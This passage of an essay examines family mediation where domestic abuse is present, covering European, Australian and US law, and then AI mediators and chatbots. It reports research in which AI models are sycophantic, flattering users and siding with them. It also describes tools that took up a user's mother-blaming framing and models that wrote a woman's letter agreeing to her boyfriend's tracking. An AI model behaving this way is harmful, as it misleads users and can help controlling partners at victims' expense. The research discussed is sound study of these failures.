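Georgia's ban also operates alongside a procedure that promotes mediation. Under the *Civil Procedure Code of Georgia*, if a party declines court mediation, the judge must find out why and explain the benefits of mediation, at a first hearing or in a call with the parties. A wife who has never reported the violence may therefore have to give her reason while her husband listens. If she invents a different reason, the ban would not apply and the judge might go on recommending mediation.

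Georgia's code of ethics for mediators, like the American standards, forbids them to help with or endorse a settlement that is plainly unlawful or immoral, according to Chitashvili. Court mediation in Georgia also normally requires at least two sessions, partly so that couples have time to consider terms they reached in the first. This gives someone who agreed because she was exhausted a chance to change her mind, though it does not remove a threat.

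Chitashvili leaves open whether a victim could cancel an agreement for duress if the mediator had missed the violence. This gap matters because mediators often miss it, and a ban on mediation cannot help someone who has already signed.

Her position is also less absolute than the ban. She writes that mediation must not go ahead once a history of violence has emerged, but elsewhere accepts that it might if the alleged victim has the emotional resources to negotiate, or if two childless partners have been violent to each other and neither dominates. These exceptions resemble Fischer and colleagues' distinction between isolated assaults and a culture of battering. They also leave the decision to the mediator's judgement again, which a ban is supposed to make unnecessary.

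### Article 48 and compulsory mediation

Article 48 of the Istanbul Convention, a 2011 Council of Europe treaty on violence against women and domestic violence, requires states to prohibit compulsory alternatives to court, including mediation, in cases involving the violence the treaty covers. The treaty has been in force for the European Union since October 2023.

*Mandatory Family Mediation Schemes in the Context of the Istanbul Convention* quotes the official reason for the rule, that victims "can never enter" such processes as the perpetrator's equals. The state should therefore give them access to a court with a neutral judge, so that domestic violence does not become a private matter again. Krieger made the same argument about American mediation in 2002.

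This reason would support a wider ban than the one in Article 48, because if a victim can never be her abuser's equal, she is not his equal when she volunteers for mediation either. But the article still lets states allow voluntary mediation. That makes better sense if its purpose is to keep a victim's way to court open, whether or not she could bargain as an equal.

The experts who monitor the treaty have considered encouragement to mediate as well as formal compulsion. They had good reason to do so, because even a judge's recommendation may put considerable pressure on a woman who fears losing her children. They criticised Slovenia because its courts often encouraged couples to settle even after serious violence, and Denmark because parents with a history of violence had to deal with custody disputes in joint meetings. They urged Norway to ensure that mediation is entirely voluntary for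 victims. They praised Italy for prohibiting mediation in domestic violence cases and for requiring family judges to ask about other proceedings against the perpetrator.

Compulsory family mediation is nevertheless common in Europe. Wolters Kluwer cites a study that found at least one form of it in 20 of the EU's 27 member states. Radanova, Korsakovienė and Krychyna (2024) write that these schemes are difficult to reconcile with proper protection for victims.

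Article 48 sets out no method for identifying the people it is meant to protect. The Council of Europe (2011), in its explanatory report, described violence against women as "still shrouded in silence", but a ban on compulsory mediation works only if someone reveals the abuse. According to Wolters Kluwer, the EU has no common method of screening for abuse before mediation, and some victims do not know that an exemption exists, especially if they have no lawyer.

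### Exemptions in Europe, Australia and the United States

States with compulsory mediation usually exempt victims of domestic violence, but they differ on who decides. In Lithuania, victims can opt out themselves. In Bulgaria, under rules since repealed, a judge could decide not to order mediation if there was evidence of abuse. The Lithuanian design is better for a woman with no police or medical report, because she can refuse without having to persuade a judge.

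Wolters Kluwer objects that neither country limited how old the violence could be. A person might use an assault from many years ago, with no bearing on the present dispute, to deny a former partner the chance to mediate. That is possible, but a time limit would do more harm. An old assault can still shape how a couple deal with each other, and the former partner loses only a conversation that the victim did not want.

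The law in England and Wales requires people to hear about mediation, but not to mediate. Since 2014, anyone seeking a court order about children or money after a separation has normally had to attend an information and assessment meeting first, unless they have evidence of domestic abuse. The government later proposed making mediation itself compulsory in many of these cases, but dropped the plan in January 2024, partly because of concerns that it could force victims to mediate.

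Australia goes further. Changes made to its Family Law Act in 2006 generally require separated parents to attempt family dispute resolution, usually mediation, before they ask a court for parenting orders. Parents are exempt if there are reasonable grounds to believe that family violence or child abuse has occurred or is a risk. The mediator must also consider whether violence, safety or unequal bargaining power affects either parent's ability to negotiate freely, and can certify that a case is unsuitable. Unlike most exemptions, the one for unequal bargaining power could in principle cover a wife who is not afraid of her husband but knows far less about money than he does.

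US states have taken several approaches to mediation in domestic abuse cases. McCutcheon, in *Addressing Domestic Violence in Mediation*, places North Carolina among those where a judge may excuse a couple from mediation for good cause. He thinks this is the worst arrangement for victims because it gives them neither certain protection nor a choice, and the result depends on how well the judge understands abuse. The judge also has a reason to refuse, since every case sent to mediation reduces the court's caseload.

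### Australia's pilot of supported mediation

An exemption spares a victim from mediation but leaves her with a court case she may be unable to afford. Australia piloted a third option, coordinated family dispute resolution, at five sites. It was for separated parents who disagreed about arrangements for their children, in cases involving past or continuing family violence.

Each family had a team. A family violence specialist supported the parent whom the service identified as the main victim, and a men's worker supported the other parent if he was a man. Each parent had a lawyer. A family mediator managed the case, and the team could call on a child specialist. The staff first assessed the danger, then prepared each parent with legal advice and counselling, and only then decided whether to hold a mediation. They followed up with the parents afterwards.

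In the pilot, unlike in ordinary power-balancing, the mediator shared the work of protecting the weaker parent with the lawyer and the violence worker. The lawyer could tell her what a court would probably order, and the violence worker could discuss what her former partner might do if she asked for that order. Both could openly take her side while the mediator stayed impartial.

The Australian Institute of Family Studies, a government research body, evaluated the pilot in 2012. Only a minority of the families who entered the programme reached mediation. The others mainly received risk assessment, legal advice and support, which may have been useful even without mediation. The evaluators found that good risk assessment and close cooperation between professions were essential, and that both took a great deal of time and money.

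The pilot could not establish whether victims got safer or fairer terms than they would have in court, because it included so few mediations and did not randomly assign parents to the programme. It does indicate how much support professionals thought these parents needed before they could bargain, which is much more than a lone mediator with a checklist and a spare room provides.

### Mediation only with the victim's consent

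Under a fourth design, couples with a history of abuse can use mediation only if the victim asks for or agrees to it. McCutcheon gives the example of Montana, where mediation could go ahead only with formal consent. Michigan's law has a similar effect for people with a protection order.

McCutcheon prefers this design because it protects victims by default and still lets them choose. He says cases of severe abuse are never suitable for mediation, even if the victim consents. In his view, the mediator should identify these cases with a tested screening interview such as the MASIC.

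McCutcheon's exception is hard to defend as an absolute rule, because in the Washington trial parents who had reported serious abuse were not clearly worse off after mediation than after court. He also puts too much confidence in the interview when he calls it "objective". A mediator can use it to learn what someone reports, but she still has to judge whether mediation would do harm.

Consent alone is a weak protection, since a husband may have told his wife to consent. Under the 2025 family code, the mediator also asks the parties questions in private and must work out safeguards with each of them. If the safeguards are not enough, the mediator must help the parties look at other ways of resolving the dispute.

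### Whether to ban mediation after abuse

Supporters of a complete ban on mediation in abuse cases believe abuse makes real negotiation impossible. McCutcheon quotes the advocate Barbara Hart, who called cooperation between spouses in these cases "an oxymoron", and the psychologist Lenore Walker, who thought mediation only reinforces men's violence. McCutcheon answers that abuse varies too much for one rule, and that a woman who cannot pay for a lawyer may have no other practical way to pursue her claim.

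Court can also be worse for some victims. Chitashvili cites the view that formal procedure and technical language increase parents' fear and leave them less able to take part. She also cites research in which mediation reduced abuse after divorce more than negotiation through lawyers did. In the Washington trial, court was much slower, and a woman waiting for an order remains in dispute with her abuser.

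Those who defend bans can reply that a victim's choice to mediate may not be her own. A ban removes one thing her husband can pressure her into. It also lets her refuse without seeming to defy him, since she can truthfully say that the law does not allow mediation. They can add that if courts are slow, expensive and frightening, the state should improve them instead of offering victims a cheaper process with fewer protections.

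That is a good argument about what the state owes victims, but it does not help a woman who has to use the courts as they are. A ban on mediation also does not stop her from bargaining with her husband. If she cannot afford a trial, they may settle on their own, without separate rooms or anyone to ask whether she feels safe. And if she hides the abuse so that she can mediate, she may end up in a joint session with no precautions.

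The case against compulsory mediation is much stronger than the case for a complete ban on mediation in abuse cases, because a victim who can refuse loses nothing if she would rather go to court. The case for a ban depends more on local conditions. If a court has guards, trained mediators and separate rooms, a ban would deny some women a process that they may find safer than a hearing. A ban may be the better rule where the mediator is untrained and both parties must share a table, until those protections are in place.

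## How AI systems handle conflict and signs of abuse

A woman who cannot afford a trial or a mediator can now describe her dispute to a chatbot. Solicitors Journal's *Does AI Help Or Hinder Litigants-in-Person in the Family Court?* reports that parents and former spouses turn to chatbots when they cannot get legal advice.

These chatbots run on large language models, programs that generate text in reply to what someone writes. A model can mediate a couple's dispute by exchanging messages with both partners, or it can assist only one partner, in which case the other may never learn of the conversation.

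### Arguing over a basketball jersey

Researchers at the University of Southern California have tested AI mediators with a role-play about an online purchase. A buyer orders a basketball jersey, believes the seller sent the wrong one and asks for a refund. The seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each posts a bad review of the other. They have to settle the refund, the reviews and any apologies.

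In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the records of 1,782 such disputes between volunteers. After each exchange, the model rated from 1 to 10 how badly the parties needed a mediator. The ratings averaged 5.5 in disputes that ended in deadlock and 3.2 in those the parties resolved. They were also higher when the parties later reported more frustration. In a separate comparison, 71 of 106 people preferred the model's message to one from an untrained human mediator.

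The team then collected 98 disputes that untrained people mediated live. Parties were more satisfied when the mediator stepped in at about the points that a later model, GPT-4o, would have chosen. Neither model mediated live, and OpenAI has long since replaced both, so these results are mostly of historical interest.

GPT-4's instructions were to look for escalating conflict, deadlock, misunderstanding and unreasonable demands. A better model could follow these instructions and still miss the same cases. When Claire gave up her child support, nobody raised their voice or demanded anything, so a model with these instructions would probably have seen little need to step in.

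Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, put an AI mediator into live disputes in which 164 people played the seller and GPT-4o always played the buyer. GPT-5 mediated 55 of the disputes, untrained people mediated 50, and 59 had no mediator. The parties failed to agree in 47 per cent of disputes with the AI mediator, 58 per cent with a human mediator and 54 per cent with none. These differences could easily be due to chance.

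The AI mediator, GPT-5, did calm the sellers. Another model scored the negative emotion in their messages from 0 to 1, and it fell from 0.24 to 0.18 after GPT-5 stepped in. It did not fall reliably after a human mediator did. Grillo would have wanted to know whether the sellers calmed down because the mediator had dealt with their complaint or because they had given up on it, and the scores cannot show which.

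The scores are also a poor measure of fear. Hale and Gratch checked the scores for 50 messages against human ratings and found a correlation of 0.58 for anger but only 0.03 for fear. People arguing over a jersey seldom have much to fear, so models may still be able to recognise fear in a marriage, but the experiment cannot show that an AI mediator makes anyone less afraid.

### Who gained from the AI mediator

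Hale and Gratch also measured what each side got. Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the issues according to how much they mattered. A party's score for a deal was

U = Σ wᵢ × lᵢ

where wᵢ is the number of points the party gave to issue i, and lᵢ runs from 0 for the worst result on that issue to 1 for the best. Suppose a seller gave 40 points to refusing a refund, 30 to having the buyer's review removed, and 15 each to keeping their own review up and getting an apology. A partial refund with both reviews removed and no apologies would be worth 20 + 30 = 50 points to this seller. It would be worth 44.5 to the buyer, whose priorities were the same in every dispute.

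When the two sides cared about different things, and so had more to trade, sellers scored higher with the AI mediator than with a human one. Buyers did not reliably score higher, and the increase in the combined score fell just short of statistical significance. Because a model played every buyer, the experiment cannot show how an AI mediator would divide the gains between two people.

If either side walked away, both scored zero. That rule makes sense for a dispute over a jersey, but an abused mother may do best by leaving without a deal and asking a judge for a safer order. A developer who trained an AI mediator on this score would be teaching it to keep her negotiating.

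GPT-5 suggested a trade-off at 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. Its instructions were to be neutral and guide the parties to a "voluntary agreement", yet it often proposed the terms. Hale and Gratch think language models may naturally lean towards evaluative mediation. If so, telling a model to be neutral will not be enough to make it a non-directive mediator.

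In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), 344 people bargained in pairs in January 2026 over a web domain that a geography teacher was selling to a small business owner. In one group, after each pair had made a deal, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed each side privately and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted it. Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs.

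The proposals left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs and lowered it in two. They mostly added details, such as payment dates and who would handle the transfer. People in this group still rated their deals as fairer than the others did (5.6 versus 4.8 out of 7). Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention people received in an interview or from being offered a "win-win" deal.

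A wife who had settled for £450 a month when a judge would order £900 might get a reliable payment date from such a system, but she would probably still get £450. She might also think the deal fairer than before. Because both sides must accept the revision, neither can end up with less than they first agreed, but the husband can also veto any increase.

Yang and Nyarko argue that people can safely reveal more once they have a deal. A buyer with an urgent deadline would hide it while bargaining, but can admit it once the seller can't use it to raise the price. But an abused wife's secrets can stay dangerous after she signs an agreement. If she tells the model in confidence that she is afraid, and it then proposes handing over the children at a police station, her husband may guess what she said.

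### When one side competes or gives way

Neither experiment varied the parties' power. *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) came somewhat closer by varying how the parties behaved. Its 40 disputes came from real conflicts in eight fields, including healthcare and international affairs but not family life. DeepSeek-V3.2 played every party. Eight models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, each mediated 15 versions of every dispute, for a total of 4,800 runs.

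An automatic evaluator scored how far the parties agreed, from 0 to 1, with and without a mediator. The mediator's contribution was

gain = 100 × (agreement with mediator − agreement without) / (1 − agreement without)

If the parties reached 0.4 on their own and 0.6 with a mediator, the gain would be 100 × 0.2 / 0.6, or about 33. The best mediator, GPT-5.4-mini, averaged 34.4, and the worst averaged 15.7. Developers have released much stronger models since this test in June 2026, so these scores are out of date.

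In some versions, the parties competed for their own interests or accommodated the other side's. The mediators' gains fell by 19 to 64 points with competing parties and by 14 to 67 with accommodating ones. The second drop is surprising, since people who put others first should be easy to bring to agreement. Perhaps they agreed more without help, which left the mediator less to add.

However, a simulated party that accommodates the other does so because of its instructions, not out of fear, and nothing happens to it if it refuses. The score also measures only agreement. If Daniel refused to pay and Claire gave in after a mediator stepped in, the mediator would get full marks. Yun and colleagues say that good mediation also involves procedural fairness and the parties' satisfaction, but leave these for future work.

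How Yun and colleagues chose their disputes makes this problem worse. They kept only those that failed to settle in three trial runs without a mediator, which left out disputes where one side gives in straight away and a mediator most needs to ask why.

*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) compares the legal grounds that an AI mediator relies on with those that human experts identified. This measure would help a little, because a mediator who correctly explains the law on child support gives Claire something to compare with zero support, though the explanation cannot make her feel safe enough to ask for more.

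### What role-play leaves out

*SpeakSoftly* (2026) tested AI prompts that encourage couples to use "nonviolent communication", a method of stating feelings and needs without blame, while they argue by text. Eighteen couples tried the prompts in simulated and real conflicts. Gentler wording may well help couples who argue as equals. But a controlling man can gently say "I need to know where you are", and his partner will still know that he will punish her if she does not tell him.

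*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) used AI interviews to prepare people for mediation over a conflict between roommates, in one study of 38 people and another of 22. Participants rated their own preparation immediately afterwards, and the researchers did not follow them into an actual negotiation. According to the paper, the results may not apply to family mediation.

A person playing the seller in the jersey dispute could lose a $3 bonus and close the browser, but a wife who walks away from mediation may lose her home or meet her husband at the school gate the next morning. Simulated parties also have no shared past, so no transcript of their dispute will contain a private threat like the husband's scratched nose. An AI mediator that reads only text cannot tell whether a husband is standing behind his wife while she types.

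Simulations are better at identifying bad mediators than at confirming that a mediator is good. Nobody should use a model with real families if it ignores an explicit threat in a role-play, but a model that notices the threat may still miss abuse when one partner can control the other without making threats.

### An assistant that takes the user's side

An assistant that hears from one partner has a different weakness, sycophancy, which is a tendency to side with the user. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Other members had judged all the posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of cases. Across the study's question types, the models approved of what users had done 49 per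 cent more often than people did.

These tests were run between March and August 2025, according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. The models included GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which newer ones have since replaced. More recently, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. According to the passage that Willison (2026) quotes in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of these conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships. The two studies measured different things, so Anthropic's lower figures do not show that the problem has shrunk.

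Cheng and colleagues also tested what sycophancy does to people. Some participants got replies that endorsed their behaviour, while others got replies that disapproved of it:

| What participants did | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined a conflict and read a reply in a warm or neutral style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
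| Imagined a conflict and read a reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Discussed a real conflict of their own in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

*The percentages compare the average ratings of people who got endorsing replies with those of people who got disapproving ones.*

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read endorsing ones. The endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. These findings should still apply to newer models, because they concern how people react to approval. But the researchers deliberately chose fairly minor conflicts for the live chats, so the results cannot show how an abusive man, who may already be certain that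 he is right, would respond.

Participants often described the sycophantic replies as "objective" or "fair". They also trusted these replies more and were more eager to use the same model again, which gives developers a commercial reason not to fix the problem.

The experiments had no neutral replies for comparison because, as Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies as approval. This matters for anyone who wants an assistant to work like a transformative mediator. In mediation, the other partner is there to disagree, but a husband who reads his complaint back in clearer words in a private chat may conclude that the assistant agrees with him.

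### Why deferring to the user is not neutral

Suppose Daniel tells an assistant that Claire is bleeding him dry and that he plans to seek custody unless she drops her claim for £600 a month. A sycophantic assistant says he is right to stand up for himself and helps him write the message. That evening, Claire tells the same assistant she is thinking of giving up the money to keep the peace, and it praises her for putting Ella first.

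The assistant treated both users the same way, but Daniel gets what he wants from both conversations. He was planning to take something and Claire was planning to give it up, so encouraging them both helps him. If only one of them uses the assistant, it favours that person, but giving them equal access would not make it neutral.

Sycophancy can help the weaker partner. If Claire had written that she planned to ask for the full £600, the assistant's approval might have given her the confidence to do it. Victims also have good reason to want someone to believe them. But the same assistant would accept Daniel's claim to be the victim just as readily, without having heard Claire's account.

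### Turning claims into questions

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested a simple remedy for sycophancy. The researchers wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and put each in 11 versions. Some versions stated a plain claim, a belief or a firm conviction. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 440 prompts, and two models scored the answers for sycophancy.

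The models showed almost no sycophancy when users asked questions. Sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher when users made claims, and rose further when the user sounded more certain or wrote in the first person. Telling a model to turn the claim into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. The models were also more sycophantic about relationships than about medical topics.

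The effect of certainty could work against abused partners. In British mediation recordings, Greatbatch and Dingwall found that victims tended to mention violence tentatively. If Claire writes that she might be overreacting and Daniel writes that he is convinced she is unstable, a model may support his claim about her more firmly than her worry about him. Dubois and colleagues did not test couples, so this is only a prediction, which researchers could easily check by giving a model both sides of the same dispute.

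Turning a user's statements into questions would reduce some of this bias, but it cannot supply missing facts. An assistant that changes "she is unstable" to "is she unstable?" still has only Daniel's account. The technique could also do harm in an emergency. A woman who writes that her husband is going to kill her needs help getting to safety, not a balanced discussion of whether he will. The 40 questions had no clear answers, so the study does not show how the technique would work when someone discloses urgent danger.

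### Recognising abuse when the user blames the victim

A good test of whether a model recognises coercive control would include accounts from both partners in abusive and non-abusive relationships, and count missed cases and false alarms. An informal trial by David Mandel, who runs a domestic abuse training organisation, is much weaker evidence but gives some useful examples.

In *AI Can Make Mother-Blaming Sound Professional*, Mandel describes posing as a child protection investigator to test two widely used AI tools, which he does not name. He told them he was worried about a mother who was endangering her children by staying with an abusive boyfriend. He then said he wanted to talk about the mother, because she had grown up in foster care and had "a history of picking abusive partners".

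The first tool went along with this. It advised him to avoid victim-blaming language, but its suggested replacement still attributed the danger to the mother's history. It also offered to write a "neutral" summary for the case file. The second tool did much better at first. It named coercive control, warned that leaving is often the most dangerous time, and said that staying did not prove the mother was failing to protect her children. But after the second message, it too listed problems that her childhood might have caused and did not ask what the boyfriend had done.

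So a model can contain a good deal of information about abuse and still follow the user's view of who the problem is. An abusive man could steer the conversation towards his partner's faults, as Mandel did in his tests. Mandel's own organisation was about to launch one of the three tools he tested, and he judged it the best. He reports only one conversation with each, and different wording might have produced different answers. He also cites research by Prama and colleagues, who found that models' detection of abuse changed with the gender of the people in a scenario.

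Scripted disclosures like Mandel's have other limits. He said in his first message that this was a domestic abuse case, so the tools did not have to recognize the abuse themselves. Many real victims never use the word "abuse", which is why the MASIC asks about particular acts. A script also cannot show what happens after the chat. Even a seemingly safe reply, such as a list of shelters, could endanger a woman if her partner checks her phone.

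### Abusive partners who use AI

Abusers can also use AI to deceive a court. Solicitors Journal reports that family lawyers in England have seen people misuse apps that generate convincing fake message threads, and that American lawyers have faced doctored recordings in custody disputes. A controlling parent can use AI to write a polished statement that makes false allegations look respectable. The article gives no figures on how common any of this is.

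It is harder to say how readily an assistant will help with such things. Cheng and colleagues gave their 11 models thousands of statements about possibly harmful acts, including lying and forging a signature. On average, the models endorsed the act in 47 per cent of the cases where they took a clear position. But endorsing an act is different from helping with it, and newer models may behave differently.

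Fake recordings can hurt victims even in cases where no one has used one. Once judges know how easy it is to fake a recording, an abuser can claim that a real one is fake. A forensic expert may be able to determine whether it is real, but a victim without a lawyer probably can't afford to hire an expert.

The same technology could do a lot for a wife whose husband has always handled the money, such as explaining court forms, translating orders into plain English and helping her work through bank statements. But she would have to check what it told her. In a 2025 Court of Appeal case, a mother without a lawyer relied on an AI-generated argument that cited nonexistent cases. Solicitors Journal also warns that AI may widen the gap between parents if only one of them can use it well. A man who controls his wife's phone and computer can keep her from using it well.

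## When an AI that serves party agency should intervene

An AI might aim only to help the people in a dispute decide for themselves, an ideal similar to the one Bush and Folger set for mediators. Such an AI has no view on who should keep the house and gets no credit for a settlement, but it can still have a reason to step in when one party dominates the other. If a wife agrees because her husband will hurt her for refusing, he has made the decision, and an AI that writes up their agreement has failed at its aim.

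Take the wife whose husband offers her £5,000 when a court would probably give her £20,000. She does better to accept if

o > c − k − f

Here o is the offer, c is what the court would award her, k is the expense and strain of going to court, and f is the harm she expects from her husband if she refuses. Suppose c is £20,000 and k is £4,000. If she did not fear him, she would refuse any offer below £16,000. People don't value a beating in pounds, but if she would give up £12,000 to avoid one, an offer of £5,000 becomes worth taking. An AI that knows only that she accepted cannot tell whether she is afraid of him or just dreads going to court.

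A power-balancing mediator might try to raise the offer. An AI that serves agency has no reason to care about the offer, but it should care about f, because through it the husband makes the wife's decision for her. The AI can rarely stop him from threatening her, but it can try to find out whether he does, avoid making things worse, and refuse to treat agreement given out of fear as freely given.

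### Danger to someone

Few people would object to an AI stepping in when somebody may get hurt. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for its models, tells the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm without judging the user or taking over. In one example, an assistant watching over video as someone cooks should keep quiet when the cook walks away from the pan but speak up when black smoke appears.

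Abuse often gives no clear signal. A husband can threaten his wife by scratching his nose, and nobody else would recognize the threat. An AI that waits for clear signs will miss it, but one that warns at faint signs will alarm many couples who are in no danger. A warning can also set off the violence, and a woman who has lived with a man for ten years can predict what will provoke him better than any model can.

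An AI can reduce this problem by requiring less evidence for a quiet question than for an open warning. If the danger is clear, it should put safety before resolving the dispute. It should not tell the abused party to leave that night, because leaving can be the most dangerous moment.

### No real right of exit

A party's inability to refuse is the trigger for intervention that follows most directly from the aim of agency. When a woman cannot refuse, an AI that helps her express herself is only helping her to concede more clearly.

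Almost everyone feels trapped during a divorce, because court is slow and expensive and people dread being alone or losing time with their children. An AI that treated all of this as a lack of exit would intervene in nearly every case. It should therefore count only what the other party would do to punish a refusal (f) and leave out these other pressures (k).

Lawful threats remain hard to classify. Daniel, in the earlier example, planned to seek custody unless Claire dropped her claim for £600 a month. He is entitled to apply, but a father who thought his daughter should live with him would do so whether or not her mother claimed money. Daniel would apply only if Claire kept her claim, so he is using the application to punish her. An assistant that has heard only from Claire may be unable to tell whether he sincerely wants custody or is threatening to seek it as a punishment. It can still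 tell her that courts generally decide custody on the child's interests, which may make the threat less frightening.

### Concealed information

An AI can respond to a hidden savings account by asking both spouses for their bank statements. This is a mild intervention because the spouses still decide every term of their agreement.

But some secrets protect the weaker party. A wife may be hiding the address of a flat she is about to rent, or the fact that she has seen a lawyer. An AI mediator that made both sides reveal everything would expose these secrets to her husband. The trigger for intervention should cover only what the other party has a right to know, such as income and assets.

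Suppose the husband tells an AI mediator about the account in confidence. Under OpenAI's rules, it should keep users' private content confidential by default, but should not mislead anyone by withholding facts that would materially change their understanding. The confidentiality rule has higher authority, so the mediator would keep his secret. It could still refuse to finish the agreement until both parties had produced their statements.

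### A grossly one-sided agreement

Someone who gives up their home, savings and weekends with their children usually has a reason. It may be fear, but it may also be guilt, a job abroad, inherited money or a wish to get the dispute over with. An AI that serves party agency can therefore treat terrible terms only as evidence that something may be wrong.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 agreements are made out of fear. Of those 100, 40 are grossly one-sided, as are 45 of the 900 made freely. An AI that picked out all 85 one-sided agreements would find that 47 per cent were made out of fear, and it would miss 60 frightened people whose terms looked ordinary. This would justify asking a question in all 85 cases but not refusing to help, because more than half of the refusals would overrule someone who had agreed freely.

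Some critics would answer that a terrible bargain is unjust even if both parties made it freely. They may be right, but an AI that blocked it for this reason would be enforcing a standard of fairness that the couple had never accepted.

### Harm to children who are not present

Two well-informed parents who are not afraid of each other can still agree on something that endangers their child, who has not consented. An AI that served only the parties' agency would have no reason to intervene, which is a good reason to give it a second aim of protecting the child.

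Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, requires Claude to consider the wellbeing of people outside the conversation when a user's wishes conflict with that wellbeing. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but does not break safety codes that protect others.

But parents usually know their children far better than an outsider does, and outsiders who overrule them can be badly wrong, as Linda's mediator was. Mothers may also stop mentioning risks if they think an assistant will report them. An AI should therefore act on signs of danger, such as assaults at handovers or a parent driving the child while drunk, and leave decisions about bedtimes and schools to the parents.

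### Six responses, from asking to ending the session

An AI that has a reason to intervene still has to decide how far to go. These responses run from the one that takes over least to the one that takes over most:

| Response | What it takes over | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Ask privately | Almost nothing | Any sign of the five triggers |
| Give information | Some control over what the user considers | One-sided terms, or facts the user may not know |
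| Slow down | The timing | Pressure to sign quickly |
| Suggest independent help | Some control over who else gets involved | Fear, danger or legal ignorance |
| Decline to draft | The document | A user who says she cannot refuse, hidden assets, or danger to a child |
| End the session | The process | A joint session in which one party cannot speak safely |

The order ranks interventions by how much control the AI takes, not by how dangerous they are. A private question takes very little control, but it could be more dangerous than a refusal if the wrong person reads it. Slowing down can also anger a partner who set the deadline.

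Declining to draft is the hardest response to judge. *Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) tested seven models with a request from a fictional woman whose boyfriend wanted to track her phone. She had refused, and now wanted an apology letter that took all the blame and promised to comply. The 72 prompts covered nine languages and varied the boyfriend's reasons and distress.

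GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter. The other five models refused more than three times as often in English as in Chinese. They refused more often when the boyfriend said he wanted to protect the woman, but no more often when he said an ex had cheated on him than when he spoke only of love. Some replies contradicted themselves. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash told the woman that her boyfriend's argument was manipulation, then wrote a letter in which she agreed to the tracking, and he would see only the letter if she sent it.

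Chang and colleagues treat declining as part of a protective reply. They argue that an advocate for abused women would help a woman think the request through and leave the decision with her. But they tested replies to a script, so they could not show that declining makes a real woman safer, and someone whose partner expects a letter tonight may be worse off without one.

*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that having the final choice over an AI-written text does not by itself give someone control over what the text does. An assistant therefore can't assume that a draft is safe just because the user can throw it away. A finished agreement makes signing the easiest next step for the user and gives her partner something to hold her to.

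Refusing also has risks. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* that people refused by one system often move to another with fewer safeguards. A frightened user who is flatly refused may find a chatbot that writes the agreement without asking any questions. An assistant that declines should therefore keep talking and offer other help.

An assistant should almost never end a conversation with a frightened user who is alone, because the conversation may be the only help she has. But an AI mediating between two people can end the joint session when one of them cannot speak safely, as a human mediator would, and give no reason that points to that person.

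### How an AI's position differs from a mediator's

A mediator who follows the 2025 family code interviews each party privately before they meet. A chatbot usually starts with a request from one party and cannot ask the other for their side. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude typically cannot verify who it is talking to. The user may be a wife, her husband using her account, or a wife whose husband is standing behind her.

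Mary-Anne Popescu, who heads Ontario's association of family mediators, argues in AFCC Ontario's *Let People Lead and Let AI Assist* that AI cannot hear hesitation or notice when "I'm fine" means the opposite. She adds that survivors often disclose abuse only after someone has patiently earned their trust, so AI cannot replace a human screener.

The Indiana study gives some reason to doubt this, since parents there reported violence on paper that their mediators had missed. Parents might also report violence to a chatbot that asked about particular acts, though researchers would have to test this with separating couples. Popescu's argument about what happens after a disclosure is stronger, since a chatbot cannot walk anyone to her car.

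An AI also repeats its mistakes. A mediator who gets two of 100 cases a year badly wrong harms two families. An assistant with the same error rate would harm 2,000 families in 100,000 conversations, often in the same way. A controlling man who discovered which words made it back down could tell other men. But a developer who finds the mistake can correct it for everyone at once, which no professional body can do with its mediators.

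For this reason, Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and look for the best reply to all of them. The company writes that Claude's replies are "more like policies than individual choices".

### What developers and the Family Mediation Council have published

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models to leave personal decisions to the user. When a user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, OpenAI's assistant should help her think about it but not answer for her. It must also have no agenda of its own, so it can't steer her by leaving out relevant facts. In another example, a user is worried about a stranger lingering outside the house. The assistant may tell her to call the emergency services, but it oversteps if it says it is contacting the police itself.

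According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag worrying conversations, trained staff review them, and the company itself notifies the police if a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. The policy is mainly about users who may commit violence, so OpenAI might report threats against Claire that Daniel types himself, even though it would not report her description of them. OpenAI also planned to let adults name a trusted contact, who would be notified when the user may need support. A controlling husband who set up his wife's account could name himself as that contact.

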